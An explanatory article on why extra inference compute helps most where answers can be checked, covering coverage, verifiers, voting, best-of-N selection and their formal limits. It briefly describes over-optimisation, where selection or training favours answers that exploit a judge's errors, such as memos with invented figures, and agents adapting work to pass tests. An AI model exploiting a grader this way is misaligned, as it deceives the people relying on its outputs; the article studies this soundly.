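# Why extra inference compute pays off where answers can be checked and stalls elsewhere

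## What inference compute is and what counts as a check

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses to perform a task, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Researchers usually measure it in dollars or in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Models often do better when they can use more of it on a single task, but the gain varies greatly between kinds of task. A common explanation is that extra compute helps where there is a quick, easy way to check the answer, and that gains stall where no such check exists.

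Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that converts the dates people type into one standard format. The project already has forty tests, short programs that give the function a date and compare its output with the correct one. A city council asks the same model whether to charge drivers for entering the city centre. Each request first gets 20,000 tokens and then two million, a hundred times as many.

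For the date function, the larger budget allows a hundred separate attempts. If one attempt in twenty is correct, a hundred independent attempts will include at least one correct function more than 99 times in 100, and running the tests can identify it within minutes. Real gains are smaller but can be steady. In hacking tasks, where a break-in either works or does not, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings.

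The council can have a hundred memos for the same money. One may well be better than the others, but somebody would have to read them all to find it, and the charge's effect on traffic would only show years later. The memos may also hardly differ. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) drew up to 64 answers per question from three small models, grouped the answers by meaning and returned a typical answer from the largest group. On mathematics problems this raised accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points over a single answer. On open-ended prompts it added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", one model opened all 64 answers with the same framing and varied only the factors it listed. These models are tiny by current standards, so the contrast between mathematics and open-ended prompts is more informative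 than the exact figures.

### Budgets and ways to spend them

A token budget is a cap on how many tokens a model may read and write during one attempt. Researchers draw the boundary differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counted everything the tested model read, wrote and reasoned through, but left out the tokens of the separate model that graded some of the answers. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, use a wider definition, in which every step has a cost, including each call to a checking procedure, and the costs must add up to no more than the budget B. They then define a scaling curve:

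G(B) = E[U(answer produced within budget B)]

U is the usefulness of the answer, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and E is the average over tasks and the randomness in the model's output. The definition doesn't require G to rise with B. A plateau is a stretch of the tested range where G barely rises.

Counting the compute for checking as well as writing matters for the council, because running forty tests takes very little, while carefully reading a hundred memos could take more than writing them.

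Serial scaling spends the whole budget on one longer attempt. The model writes the date function, runs it, finds that "3 Mar 24" crashes it, and repairs it, for up to two million tokens. Parallel scaling divides the same budget among independent attempts, such as the hundred short ones above. In a single attempt, as Hariri and colleagues point out, the model can recover from an early misunderstanding only by revising its own work. Independent attempts start afresh, but the model can't use an error found in one to improve another. Many systems combine the two approaches. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes hybrids that start several lines of reasoning, score them while they are unfinished, and continue only the promising ones.

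Coverage, also written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. Selection is the step that picks which attempt to deliver as the answer. The 99 percent figure for the date function is coverage, so the programmer benefits from it only if selection picks a correct attempt.

Without the forty tests, the system might fall back on voting and return the behaviour that most attempts share. If most of the wrong functions read 03/04 as March 4 when the project's users mean 3 April, the vote will select that mistake, and more attempts will only make that result more certain. Bay and Yearick (2026) argue in *When More Sampling Hurts* that oversampling can make a model's answer worse in this way.

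### Kinds of verifier

A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed answer. Many researchers reserve the word for a trained neural network, but Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* also applies it to programs and human readers. This wider sense is more useful for comparing tasks.

Some verifiers are ordinary programs: a test suite, or software that checks a formal proof line by line. An answer can pass these checks and still not be what people want. If no test includes 29 February, for example, a function that mishandles leap years can pass. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a false positive, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that false positives limit the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach, however large the compute budget.

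Other verifiers are models. A reward model is trained to predict how good people or a grader would find an answer. It outputs a number, which developers use to select answers, monitor a running system or train one, according to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). V and colleagues distinguish reward models that score only the final answer from those that score each step of the reasoning. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade answers. Hariri and colleagues treat all of these as proxies whose value depends on how they are trained and used. They note that an answer's length and its position in a list are known to influence LLM judges. A proxy may also fail to distinguish between candidates. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) plots 180 candidate scores, of which 139 lie between 0.45 and 0.55. When scores are this close, small errors can change which candidate wins.

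Advice to a council is an open-ended task, with no single right answer and no automatic check. Graders of such work often use a rubric, a list of criteria usually written by experts. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for legal, tax and journalistic work, describes the method in detail. Lawyers and tax specialists, typically with more than ten years' experience, wrote research questions, researched the answers themselves, and listed what a good reply must contain. One item on the list is whether a report on defamation explains when an opinion can still give grounds for a lawsuit. An LLM judge marks each item as addressed (1 point), partially addressed (half a point), or missing or contradicted (0).

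The rubric makes grading easy only after an expert has done the research, and only for that one question. For policy advice, even the criteria are unsettled. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), language models wrote recommendations to public agencies, and LLM judges and people graded them. Subject experts rated most of the recommendations as actionable, but the paper calls for more suitable evaluation measures. Such ratings record how a recommendation reads to an expert, not whether the policy would work.

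Few tasks are completely open-ended, though. Hariri and colleagues split an output into the part a program can check and the rest. In the council's memo, a program can recompute the expected revenue and confirm that the cited studies exist, but it can't check the recommendation.

### Where a check can act

A check can happen during training, during an attempt, or at the end, when one answer is chosen. The evidence for and against the common explanation comes from all three stages, and a result about one may not apply to another.

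Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding it whenever an automatic check accepts its answer. That check may be absent when the model is in use. In Kim's example, competition mathematics, anyone with the answer key can grade a final answer at once, but without the key, checking the answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. The label "checkable" is therefore ambiguous, because such a problem is easy to check for an examiner with the key but not for the model being tested.

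A check gives the model information it can act on during an attempt. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) followed the open model Qwen3.6-27B as it repaired software inside two agent programs, which let a model issue commands and read the results. The model ran the project's tests 12 to 16 times per task in SWE-agent and 4 to 9 times in a smaller version of the same program. It solved 81 percent of one set of tasks and 69 percent of another with SWE-agent, compared with 75 and 67 percent with the smaller version, but SWE-agent cost 2.6 times as much. Further work after the first clean test run turned 24 failing repairs into passing ones and broke 3 that had been passing.

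If no tests exist, an agent can write its own from the instructions, as Kim suggests. These tests are a weaker check because a model that misreads 03/04 when writing the function may misread it again when writing the test.

Experimenters can also supply the check themselves by truthfully telling the model whether its submitted answer is correct, which is called oracle feedback. McFadyen and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without oracle feedback. Without it, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved.

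Besides selecting an answer at the end, a check can show whether further spending is worthwhile. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared the effort settings that AI companies offer their users. On easy tasks that every setting solved, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, but a user who sees only one good answer can't tell that the lowest would have been enough. Starting at the lowest setting and moving up only after a verified failure matched or beat always using the highest, across all the models and benchmarks tested. The programmer with forty tests can follow that rule, but the council can't because it has no way to verify that an answer has failed.

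### Verifier's law

The best-known statement linking checks to AI progress is about training. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Wei starts from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier or much harder than producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. A team of engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking some data-processing programs takes about as much work as writing them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer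 than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

These differences can change. An answer key or a good set of tests, prepared in advance, makes slow checking fast. Somebody prepared the forty tests, for example, before the model started.

Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable. The two running examples sit near opposite ends on almost all of them.

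| Property | The date function | Advice on the driving charge |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | The project fixes the right format | Shopkeepers, commuters and residents want different things |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | The tests run in seconds | Traffic and trade respond over years |
| Scalability: many checks can run at once | A hundred versions can run side by side | The city can try one policy at a time |
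| Low noise: the check tracks real quality closely | Good, apart from cases the tests miss | Fuel prices and new rail lines also change traffic |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked by degree | The number of tests passed gives a rough ranking | Judges can assign scores, but may disagree on the order |

The law does not imply the claim about inference compute, which concerns what happens after training. A model trained on millions of checkable problems might have learned reasoning habits that let it use a large inference budget well on problems it cannot check. A check can also be useless for training but valuable in use, such as a laboratory test that takes a week and confirms one drug candidate.

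Wei's main example, Google's AlphaEvolve, concerns use. The system repeatedly proposes solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, and improves on those that score well. The fifth property matters a great deal for this kind of search because a partial score shows which failed attempts are worth developing. It matters much less for choosing among a hundred finished date functions, where a pass-or-fail result is enough.

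### A strong and a weak form of the claim

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a moderate version of this explanation. More compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and little where feedback is weak or absent. AISI offers this as a comment on HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which every model it tested stopped improving within the usual budget. The same article lists where more compute helps, and why, as an open question.

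The strong form of the claim is that extra compute does not help without an external check. An external check uses information from outside the model, such as a test run, a measurement, an answer key or a person. The claim would be refuted as a general rule by a single well-measured case in which delivered answers improved with a larger compute budget and no such information was available.

Extra inference compute can raise scores even without feedback. On 200 mathematics problems, Ahmed and Elafifi raised one model's accuracy from 59 to 67.5 percent by taking 32 answers and returning the one the model gave most often. The grader had an answer key, but the voting procedure did not use it. McFadyen and colleagues tested models without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, and found that scores rose by 8.3 percentage points on average between 64,000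 and five million tokens. However, they gave credit if any of a model's submitted answers was right, so part of the gain may come from submitting more answers, which would not help a user who receives only one.

In the voting experiment, voting helped because right answers agreed with one another more often than wrong ones did. Restricting the strong form of the claim to tasks that nobody could check easily, even with an answer key, would avoid this counterexample, but the availability of a check would then not explain the gain.

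The weak form is that extra compute produces a larger gain when the available check is better, faster and uses fewer resources. It allows some gain without any check, so testing it requires a comparison, ideally one that changes only the check and keeps the model and task the same. If a better check regularly failed to increase the gain from extra compute, that would be evidence against the weak form. Results on Humanity's Last Exam support it. The average gain was 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without it, although the figures varied widely between models.

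Comparisons between different tasks are harder to interpret. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a test suite grades software repairs, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens and gained 0.3 points, with or without oracle feedback. The easier gains may have come earlier, since the starting budget was already large and the increase did not double it, so the small gain may not count against the weak form. A flat curve on an open-ended task is just as ambiguous. Nearly all of the answers that Ahmed and Elafifi collected on a typical open-ended prompt had the same meaning, so even a perfect judge would have had little to choose between.

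## What theory says about searching with a perfect, a faulty or no check

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving a task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When kp is well below 1, coverage is close to kp, so doubling the attempts almost doubles coverage. Once coverage is high, further attempts add little. Reaching 95 percent coverage takes about 3/p attempts (59 for p = 0.05 and 2,995 for p = 0.001).

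A perfect verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. With one, a system delivers a correct answer whenever its pool contains one, so delivered accuracy equals coverage, and any task with p above zero can be solved with enough attempts. Software that checks formal proofs comes close to this, provided the theorem is stated correctly. Rejecting some correct proofs, for instance because the checker runs out of time, does little harm. If the checker rejects half of them, the system needs about twice as many attempts.

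### When some wrong answers pass

Now let the verifier accept every correct answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The system samples until something passes. Each attempt is correct and passes with probability p, is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f, or fails the check, in which case the system tries again. Rejected attempts only cause delay, so the delivered answer is correct with probability

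p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This expression does not depend on the number of attempts. With f = 0.02, the delivered answer is correct about 72 percent of the time for p = 0.05 and about 5 percent of the time for p = 0.001, even with unlimited attempts.

A faulty check causes the most errors on hard tasks, where wrong answers far outnumber correct ones. At p = 0.05 the model writes 19 wrong answers for each correct one, and on average 0.38 of them pass. At p = 0.001 it writes 999, and about 20 pass. An answer that passes is more likely right than wrong only if p is, roughly, larger than f. To reach 95 percent accuracy at p = 0.001, the check could accept no more than about one wrong answer in 19,000. This is a problem for the approach because hard tasks are the ones for which people would want thousands of attempts.

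Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved the corresponding formula for a fixed number of attempts N. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that an attempt passes, delivered accuracy is (p/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). For f = 0.02 it gives these values:

| Attempts allowed | p = 0.05, perfect check | p = 0.05, faulty check | p = 0.001, perfect check | p = 0.001, faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
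| 10 | 40.1% | 37.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 72.4% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 72.5% | 63.2% | 4.8% |

At ten attempts, the faulty check performs almost as well as a perfect one. Iyengar proved that the loss from false positives is never more than N times f, so it can be hard to see at small budgets and still become large at bigger ones. Extrapolating from a small experiment is therefore risky. When Iyengar simulated a faulty verifier on mathematics and programming problems, a power law fitted to 32 attempts per problem was off by 7.6 percentage points on average for budgets up to 8,192 attempts, while the formula was off by 1.9. With a real test suite, the formula was better by only 0.6 points.

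When a verifier gives a score, requiring a higher score lowers f but also rejects more correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* shows that this trade-off and how well the model's output covers good answers together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

### Imperfect tests and the cost of a wrong answer

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan measured the ceiling on real code. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with a few tests per exercise. They treated these tests as the verifier and the many more tests in extended versions of both sets as the truth. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per exercise on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. In one exercise, the function must return the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also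 cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often than those from stronger models. With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy would equal the share of its passing solutions that are correct. For several weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up with GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. Most of the effect came from poor tests on some exercises. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises, fewer than 90 percent of the passing solutions were correct.

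The fraction f also depends on which model writes the answers. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a small, weak model, but 31 percent of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. A passing solution from the stronger model can still be more likely to be correct, because that model makes so few mistakes. If the weak model were right 10 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent, their passing solutions would be correct about 88 and 97 percent of the time. But f needs to be measured again after a switch to a better model.

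So far we have treated a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Under that assumption, extra attempts never lower the share of tasks solved. Stroebl and colleagues added a penalty for wrong answers: a search earned 1 point if it returned a correct solution, lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on the setting, if it returned a wrong one, and earned 0 if no solution passed the check.

With a penalty c, each further attempt on a single task has the expected value p − c(1 − p)f. This value stays the same from one attempt to the next, so the system should either continue until something passes or never start. A mixture of tasks changes this. The easy ones pass early, and a system that is still searching after several rejections is probably working on a hard one. To describe this, Stroebl and colleagues built a model with two kinds of task, using values they had observed for Llama 3.1 8B on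 HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58 percent and the model solves them 87 percent of the time. It solves the hard ones 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. From these values one can calculate what each attempt offers if all earlier ones have failed the tests:

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of a correct solution that passes | Chance of a wrong solution that passes |
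|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If the penalty for a wrong solution equals the value of a correct one, the system should give up after two attempts. If the penalty is twice that value, one attempt is best, and above about five times, the system shouldn't try at all. In the experiments with real solutions, the best number of attempts at a penalty of 4 was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With low penalties, the best number was much higher for some model families than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not find a reason. All of these figures leave out the cost of computation, which would lower the best number further.

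### Voting when there is no verifier

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly a vote settles on the most frequent answer. If the model can give m different answers and the most frequent one leads the next by a margin γ, then K independent votes return the most frequent answer with probability at least

1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2)

The bound holds whether or not that answer is correct. If 40 percent of attempts at a problem give the right answer, 30 percent give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered, a single attempt is right 40 percent of the time and a vote of 100 attempts is right about 89 percent of the time. If the first two figures are swapped, a single attempt is right 30 percent of the time, a vote of 100 about 11 percent, and a vote of 1,000 less than 0.01 percent. Coverage is still practically 100 percent, so a perfect verifier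 would find the right answer within a few dozen attempts.

Voting can work even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with 12 wrong responses in the pool. If all 12 agree, the expected accuracy of voting is 20.5 percent, and if all 12 differ, it is 97.8 percent. The success rate p alone therefore can't show whether voting will help.

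Bay and Yearick point out that the accuracy of voting, averaged over many problems, levels off at the share of problems whose most frequent answer is correct. Accuracy can decline as samples are added before it reaches that level. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) found that wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of the competition problems in MATH-500 for both models they tested. They conclude that agreement among samples shows only that an answer is stable, and that certifying accuracy requires problems with known answers.

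A panel of LLM judges has the same weakness, since a majority vote can average out random errors but amplifies errors that most of the judges share. Iyengar showed that extra judge calls lower the accuracy ceiling exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. On MATH-500, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of all wrong answers, and going from one call to nine left delivered accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls raised it by up to 4.8 points.

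### Choosing the top scorer

Best-of-N selection draws N answers, scores each one with a reward model or judge, and returns the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus some error, so the top-scoring answer among many tends to have both high quality and an error that raises its score.

If the errors are well behaved, they only waste some of the search. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Then, on average, half of the winner's lead over the average answer is real, and quality keeps rising slowly with N. The expected top score is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for 10 answers, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) found that the upper end of real reward-model scores follows a bell curve closely enough to predict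 the top score of a large pool from a small one. However, the top score may not reflect the answer's true quality.

Selection does harm when a few bad answers receive very high scores. Imagine that one memo in a thousand about the council's driving charge contains an impressive table of invented traffic figures, and that the judge scores such memos above all others. The coverage formula applies to these memos too. A pool of 10 contains one about 1 percent of the time, a pool of 1,000 about 63 percent of the time, and a pool of 5,000 more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers call this over-optimisation: as N grows, the winner is increasingly an answer that exploits the judge's errors. (Models can also learn to exploit such errors during training.)

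Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved the main formal result on this. They measure regret, the gap in true quality between the delivered answer and the answers of a better comparison model. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model on the model's ordinary output, and R the highest possible quality. The quantity C measures how rare the good answers are. If they make up a fraction p of the model's output and the comparison model picks among them in proportion to how often the model writes each one, C is 1/p. For N large enough, and up to a constant factor, the regret of best-of-N is at most

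R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

The first term falls with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because a larger pool is also more likely to contain rare answers on which the reward model is badly wrong. Errors on one answer in a thousand hardly affect ε², but a search through thousands of answers will find them. An intermediate N is therefore best. With R = 1, C = 20 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the sum is 0.30 for 100 answers, 0.24 for about 250 and 0.51 for 2,500.

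Because a rising upper bound doesn't prove that quality falls, Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret of best-of-N grows at the rate of the second term. In experiments on grade-school math problems, they also saw accuracy rise with N and then decline, while the reward model's score for the selected answer kept rising. These results cover worst cases and particular reward models, so they don't imply that every imperfect score leads to a decline within a realistic budget.

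The decline is also avoidable. Huang and colleagues designed a selection rule that chooses at random among the high-scoring answers, giving more weight to higher scores but limiting how much weight any one answer can receive. If that limit is held fixed, the rule's guarantee does not get worse as N grows. They also proved that no selection rule, however much compute it uses, can guarantee a regret below ¼√(C · ε²) across all cases (for C of at least 16). Lowering that bound requires a more accurate reward model or a model that produces good answers more often.

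### A theorem about training

The result people cite most directly for the claim that scaling needs verification is about how a model learns. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a model to use a budget of H tokens. In verifier-free training, the model imitates n correct solutions written by an expert. In verifier-based training, the model writes n solutions of its own and learns from a grader's scores for them. A solution scores 0 until it reaches the correct answer and then 1 for every remaining token, so solutions that reach the answer earlier score higher.

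The theorem has two conditions. First, the model's solutions to a given problem must vary a lot in how many tokens they need, which Setlur and colleagues call heterogeneity. Second, the model must have a reasonable chance of writing a solution that scores clearly better than its average. When both hold, verifier-free training can fall short of the best expert by an amount proportional to H/√n, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most about H/n. If the training data grow in proportion to the token budget, the advantage of the verifier-based method grows at least as fast as √H.

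The first condition hurts imitation because the expert's solutions are all correct, but some take long detours before reaching the answer. Training only on correct solutions gives a model no signal about which ones are better, whereas scores do. The second condition ensures that there are better-than-average solutions to find. In experiments with Llama models on mathematics problems, imitation did better by 2.1 points where solutions varied little, and the verifier-based method did better by 4.7 points where they varied most.

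This is good evidence that checks during training help a model learn to use long budgets. Like Wei's law, the theorem does not show that a finished model needs a check to benefit from more compute, because Setlur and colleagues count a model as verifier-based if its training used correctness rewards, even if it then works alone. The proof also assumes that the problems in use come from the same distribution as those in training, so it does not establish whether skills learned on checked mathematics problems carry over to policy memos. The experiments on mathematics don't separate the effect of checks in training from that of checks in use, because the verifier-based method there was best-of-N with a trained verifier choosing the final answer.

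### Where the assumptions fail

The simple formulas assume a fixed p. Benchmark problems vary widely in difficulty, so putting the average success rate into the coverage formula overestimates coverage. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27 percent on problems from the MATH benchmark. The formula then predicts 96 percent coverage after ten attempts, but the success rates measured for each problem imply 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick prove that the formula always gives an upper bound when difficulty varies. They also show that under a common model of varying difficulty, the share of unsolved problems shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, which is much slower than the exponential decline for a single p.

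Independence is a reasonable assumption for fresh attempts by one model on one problem. Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between such attempts after accounting for the problem's difficulty. Different models tend to fail on the same problems, so the assumption is a poor one for them. In one of Iyengar's examples, mixing two models would have added 5 points if their failures had been independent, but it added only 1.6.

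Long attempts by agents depart further from the theory. An agent's chance of success may rise as it learns about the task, or fall if it has committed to a bad plan. The fraction f may change too, since an agent that keeps editing until the tests pass adapts its work to those tests. Some actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, also change the conditions for the next attempt.

Checks on intermediate steps make the largest difference. Consider a task of ten steps, each of which the agent gets right half the time. With a perfect check only at the end, the agent needs about 1,024 complete attempts, or some 10,000 steps, to succeed. If it can check each step before going on, it needs about 20 steps. Checking each step also improves accuracy when the check is faulty. If the check accepts 2 percent of wrong work, the delivered answer is correct about 5 percent of the time when the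 agent checks only at the end, compared with about 82 percent when it checks every step.

Li and colleagues prove a milder version of this advantage for a two-stage search. Their method writes several partial answers, completes each a few times, and uses the rest of the budget on the most promising one. Best-of-N would need a polynomially larger budget to reach the same scores. The limits on independent restarts therefore do not apply to inference compute in general, although errors in intermediate scores can also harm a search guided by them.

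These formulas are largely untested on long agentic work. Iyengar could find no public data on software agents with more than about 25 graded attempts by the same agent on the same problem, and the longest test of selection covered 16 attempts.

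## Experiments that sample many answers and choose one

Much of the research on repeated sampling builds on *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark 10,000 times. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9 percent with 100 answers per problem to 98.44 percent with 10,000. The paper then picked one answer per problem without the answer key, using the most common answer, the answer a reward model scored highest, or a vote weighted by those scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 answers. The one that improved most after that went from 40.50 to 41.41 percent of problems correct. A hundred times as much compute therefore produced a correct answer to about 20 more problems, but this method selected a correct answer for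 only about one more.

A correct answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 samples can't win a vote, but a good enough reward model could still identify it from its reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the model had reached the right answer to easier, grade-school problems. More than 90 percent followed valid steps, even on problems the model rarely got right.

Some of the coverage on MATH is probably luck, because only the final answer is checked. Pythia-160M, a model about a fiftieth the size of Llama-3-8B, solved 0.27 percent of the problems with one attempt per problem and 57 percent with 10,000. No selection method could reliably recognise lucky guesses, so the raw figures overstate how much is lost in selection.

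For most models and tasks, coverage c after k attempts roughly followed

log(c) ≈ a · k^b

where a and b are fitted constants, both negative when coverage rises with k. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies log(c) by the same factor and brings it closer to zero, which is full coverage. Near full coverage, this amounts to the power law for unsolved problems that Bay and Yearick derived. Some models never get started, however. Eight Pythia models solved none of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts each.

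Where tests could identify a correct answer, higher coverage meant more solved tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time repaired 43 percent. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model repaired more bugs than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6 against 26.7 percent) at about a fifth of the price.

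In these results, the same tests chose the repairs and graded them, so the figures can't show the false positives that limit accuracy in theory. For 11.3 percent of the bugs, the tests also gave inconsistent results on identical code, so a wrong repair had up to 250 chances to pass by luck. Excluding those bugs made little difference. On the contest problems, the tests sometimes made the opposite error, rejecting solutions known to be correct for 35 of 122 problems.

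### Ranking errors that repeated judging leaves in place

Current models still gain a lot from extra attempts when a perfect check selects the answer. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for agents, allowing five attempts instead of one raises GPT-6 Astra's score by 13.0 points and Claude Fable 5.1's by 20.9. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues cite these figures in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) and examine why models that judge their own answers achieve only part of such gains.

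They measure how well a model ranks its answers. For one problem, take every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. The ranking error is the fraction of pairs in which the incorrect answer scores at least as high as the correct one. Because a model's scores vary from one run to the next, each pair has a probability p of coming out in the wrong order. Let Z be 1 when that happens and 0 when it doesn't. The average of Z is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the expected error for the pair splits into two parts:

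p = p² + p(1 − p)

The term p² is the squared bias, which is the squared distance between the average of Z and its ideal value of zero. The term p(1 − p) is the variance, which measures how inconsistent the judge is. At p = 0.5 the judge is guessing, and both terms are 0.25. At p = 0.9 the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is only 0.09, because the judge is consistent and usually wrong.

Suppose a problem yields ten such pairs. In eight of them the correct answer has the higher average score, but the judge is so noisy that it misranks each pair 40 percent of the time. In the other two, the incorrect answer has the higher average score and wins 90 percent of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, averaging more judgements per answer has this effect:

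| Judgements averaged | p in the eight pairs | p in the two pairs | Squared bias | Variance | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Averaging corrects the judge's errors on the eight pairs, which lowers the variance and, at first, the bias. It also makes the judge's wrong verdicts on the other two pairs more consistent, so the error rate can't fall below the share of all pairs that those two make up.

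Buvanesh and colleagues designed a scoring method, SCORPIO, to reduce both parts. It shuffles the candidates, splits them into groups of four, and has the model score each group's answers together. It repeats this with new groups, averages each answer's scores, and returns the answer with the highest average. One round over 128 candidates takes 32 calls instead of 128.

Judging in groups also lets the model use one answer to find the fault in another. One competition problem asks for the smallest possible value of xyz, given three equations in positive numbers x, y and z. Of 128 answers, 45 gave the correct value, 1/576, and 67 gave 576, so a vote would have picked the wrong one. The wrong solutions assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. The model gave one of these solutions 10, the top mark, in 19 of 20 runs when scoring it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 runs when scoring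 it in random groups of four. In one such group, the model found that the final answers differed, checked whether the numbers had to exceed 1, and identified the unjustified assumption.

The main tests used two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition mathematics, programming and puzzles. Each model wrote 128 candidates per problem and judged them itself. SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the strongest rival method's on mathematics and puzzles, and about the same on programming. Its accuracy still levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128.

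Increasing the rounds of scoring from 10 to 20 reduced the variance by 19 to 28 percent but changed the squared bias by at most 8 percent. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66 to 87 percent of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues project that this share would reach 91 to 99 percent with unlimited rounds, though this projection extends a fitted curve well beyond the data.

Using a different judge helped more than running further rounds with the same one. When GPT-OSS-20B judged the smaller Qwen model's answers, the accuracy of the chosen answer rose from 67.6 to 75.0 percent on mathematics and from 57.0 to 71.6 percent on programming. Part of this gain must come from GPT-OSS being the more capable model, but judges of similar quality also made different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as Qwen on programming, but the two disagreed on 13.9 percent of the pairs, so combining them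 might remove some errors that neither can remove alone.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* gives more reason for optimism about improving the judge. It reports that finer score scales, repeated evaluation and separate scores for separate criteria all improve best-of-N selection on long tasks. Repeated evaluation mainly reduces variance, while separate criteria could reduce bias by making the judge check things it would otherwise skip. Buvanesh and colleagues found that SCORPIO scored 8 points higher on mathematics than that paper's tournament method, but they used a single criterion, so they did not test whether separate criteria reduce bias.

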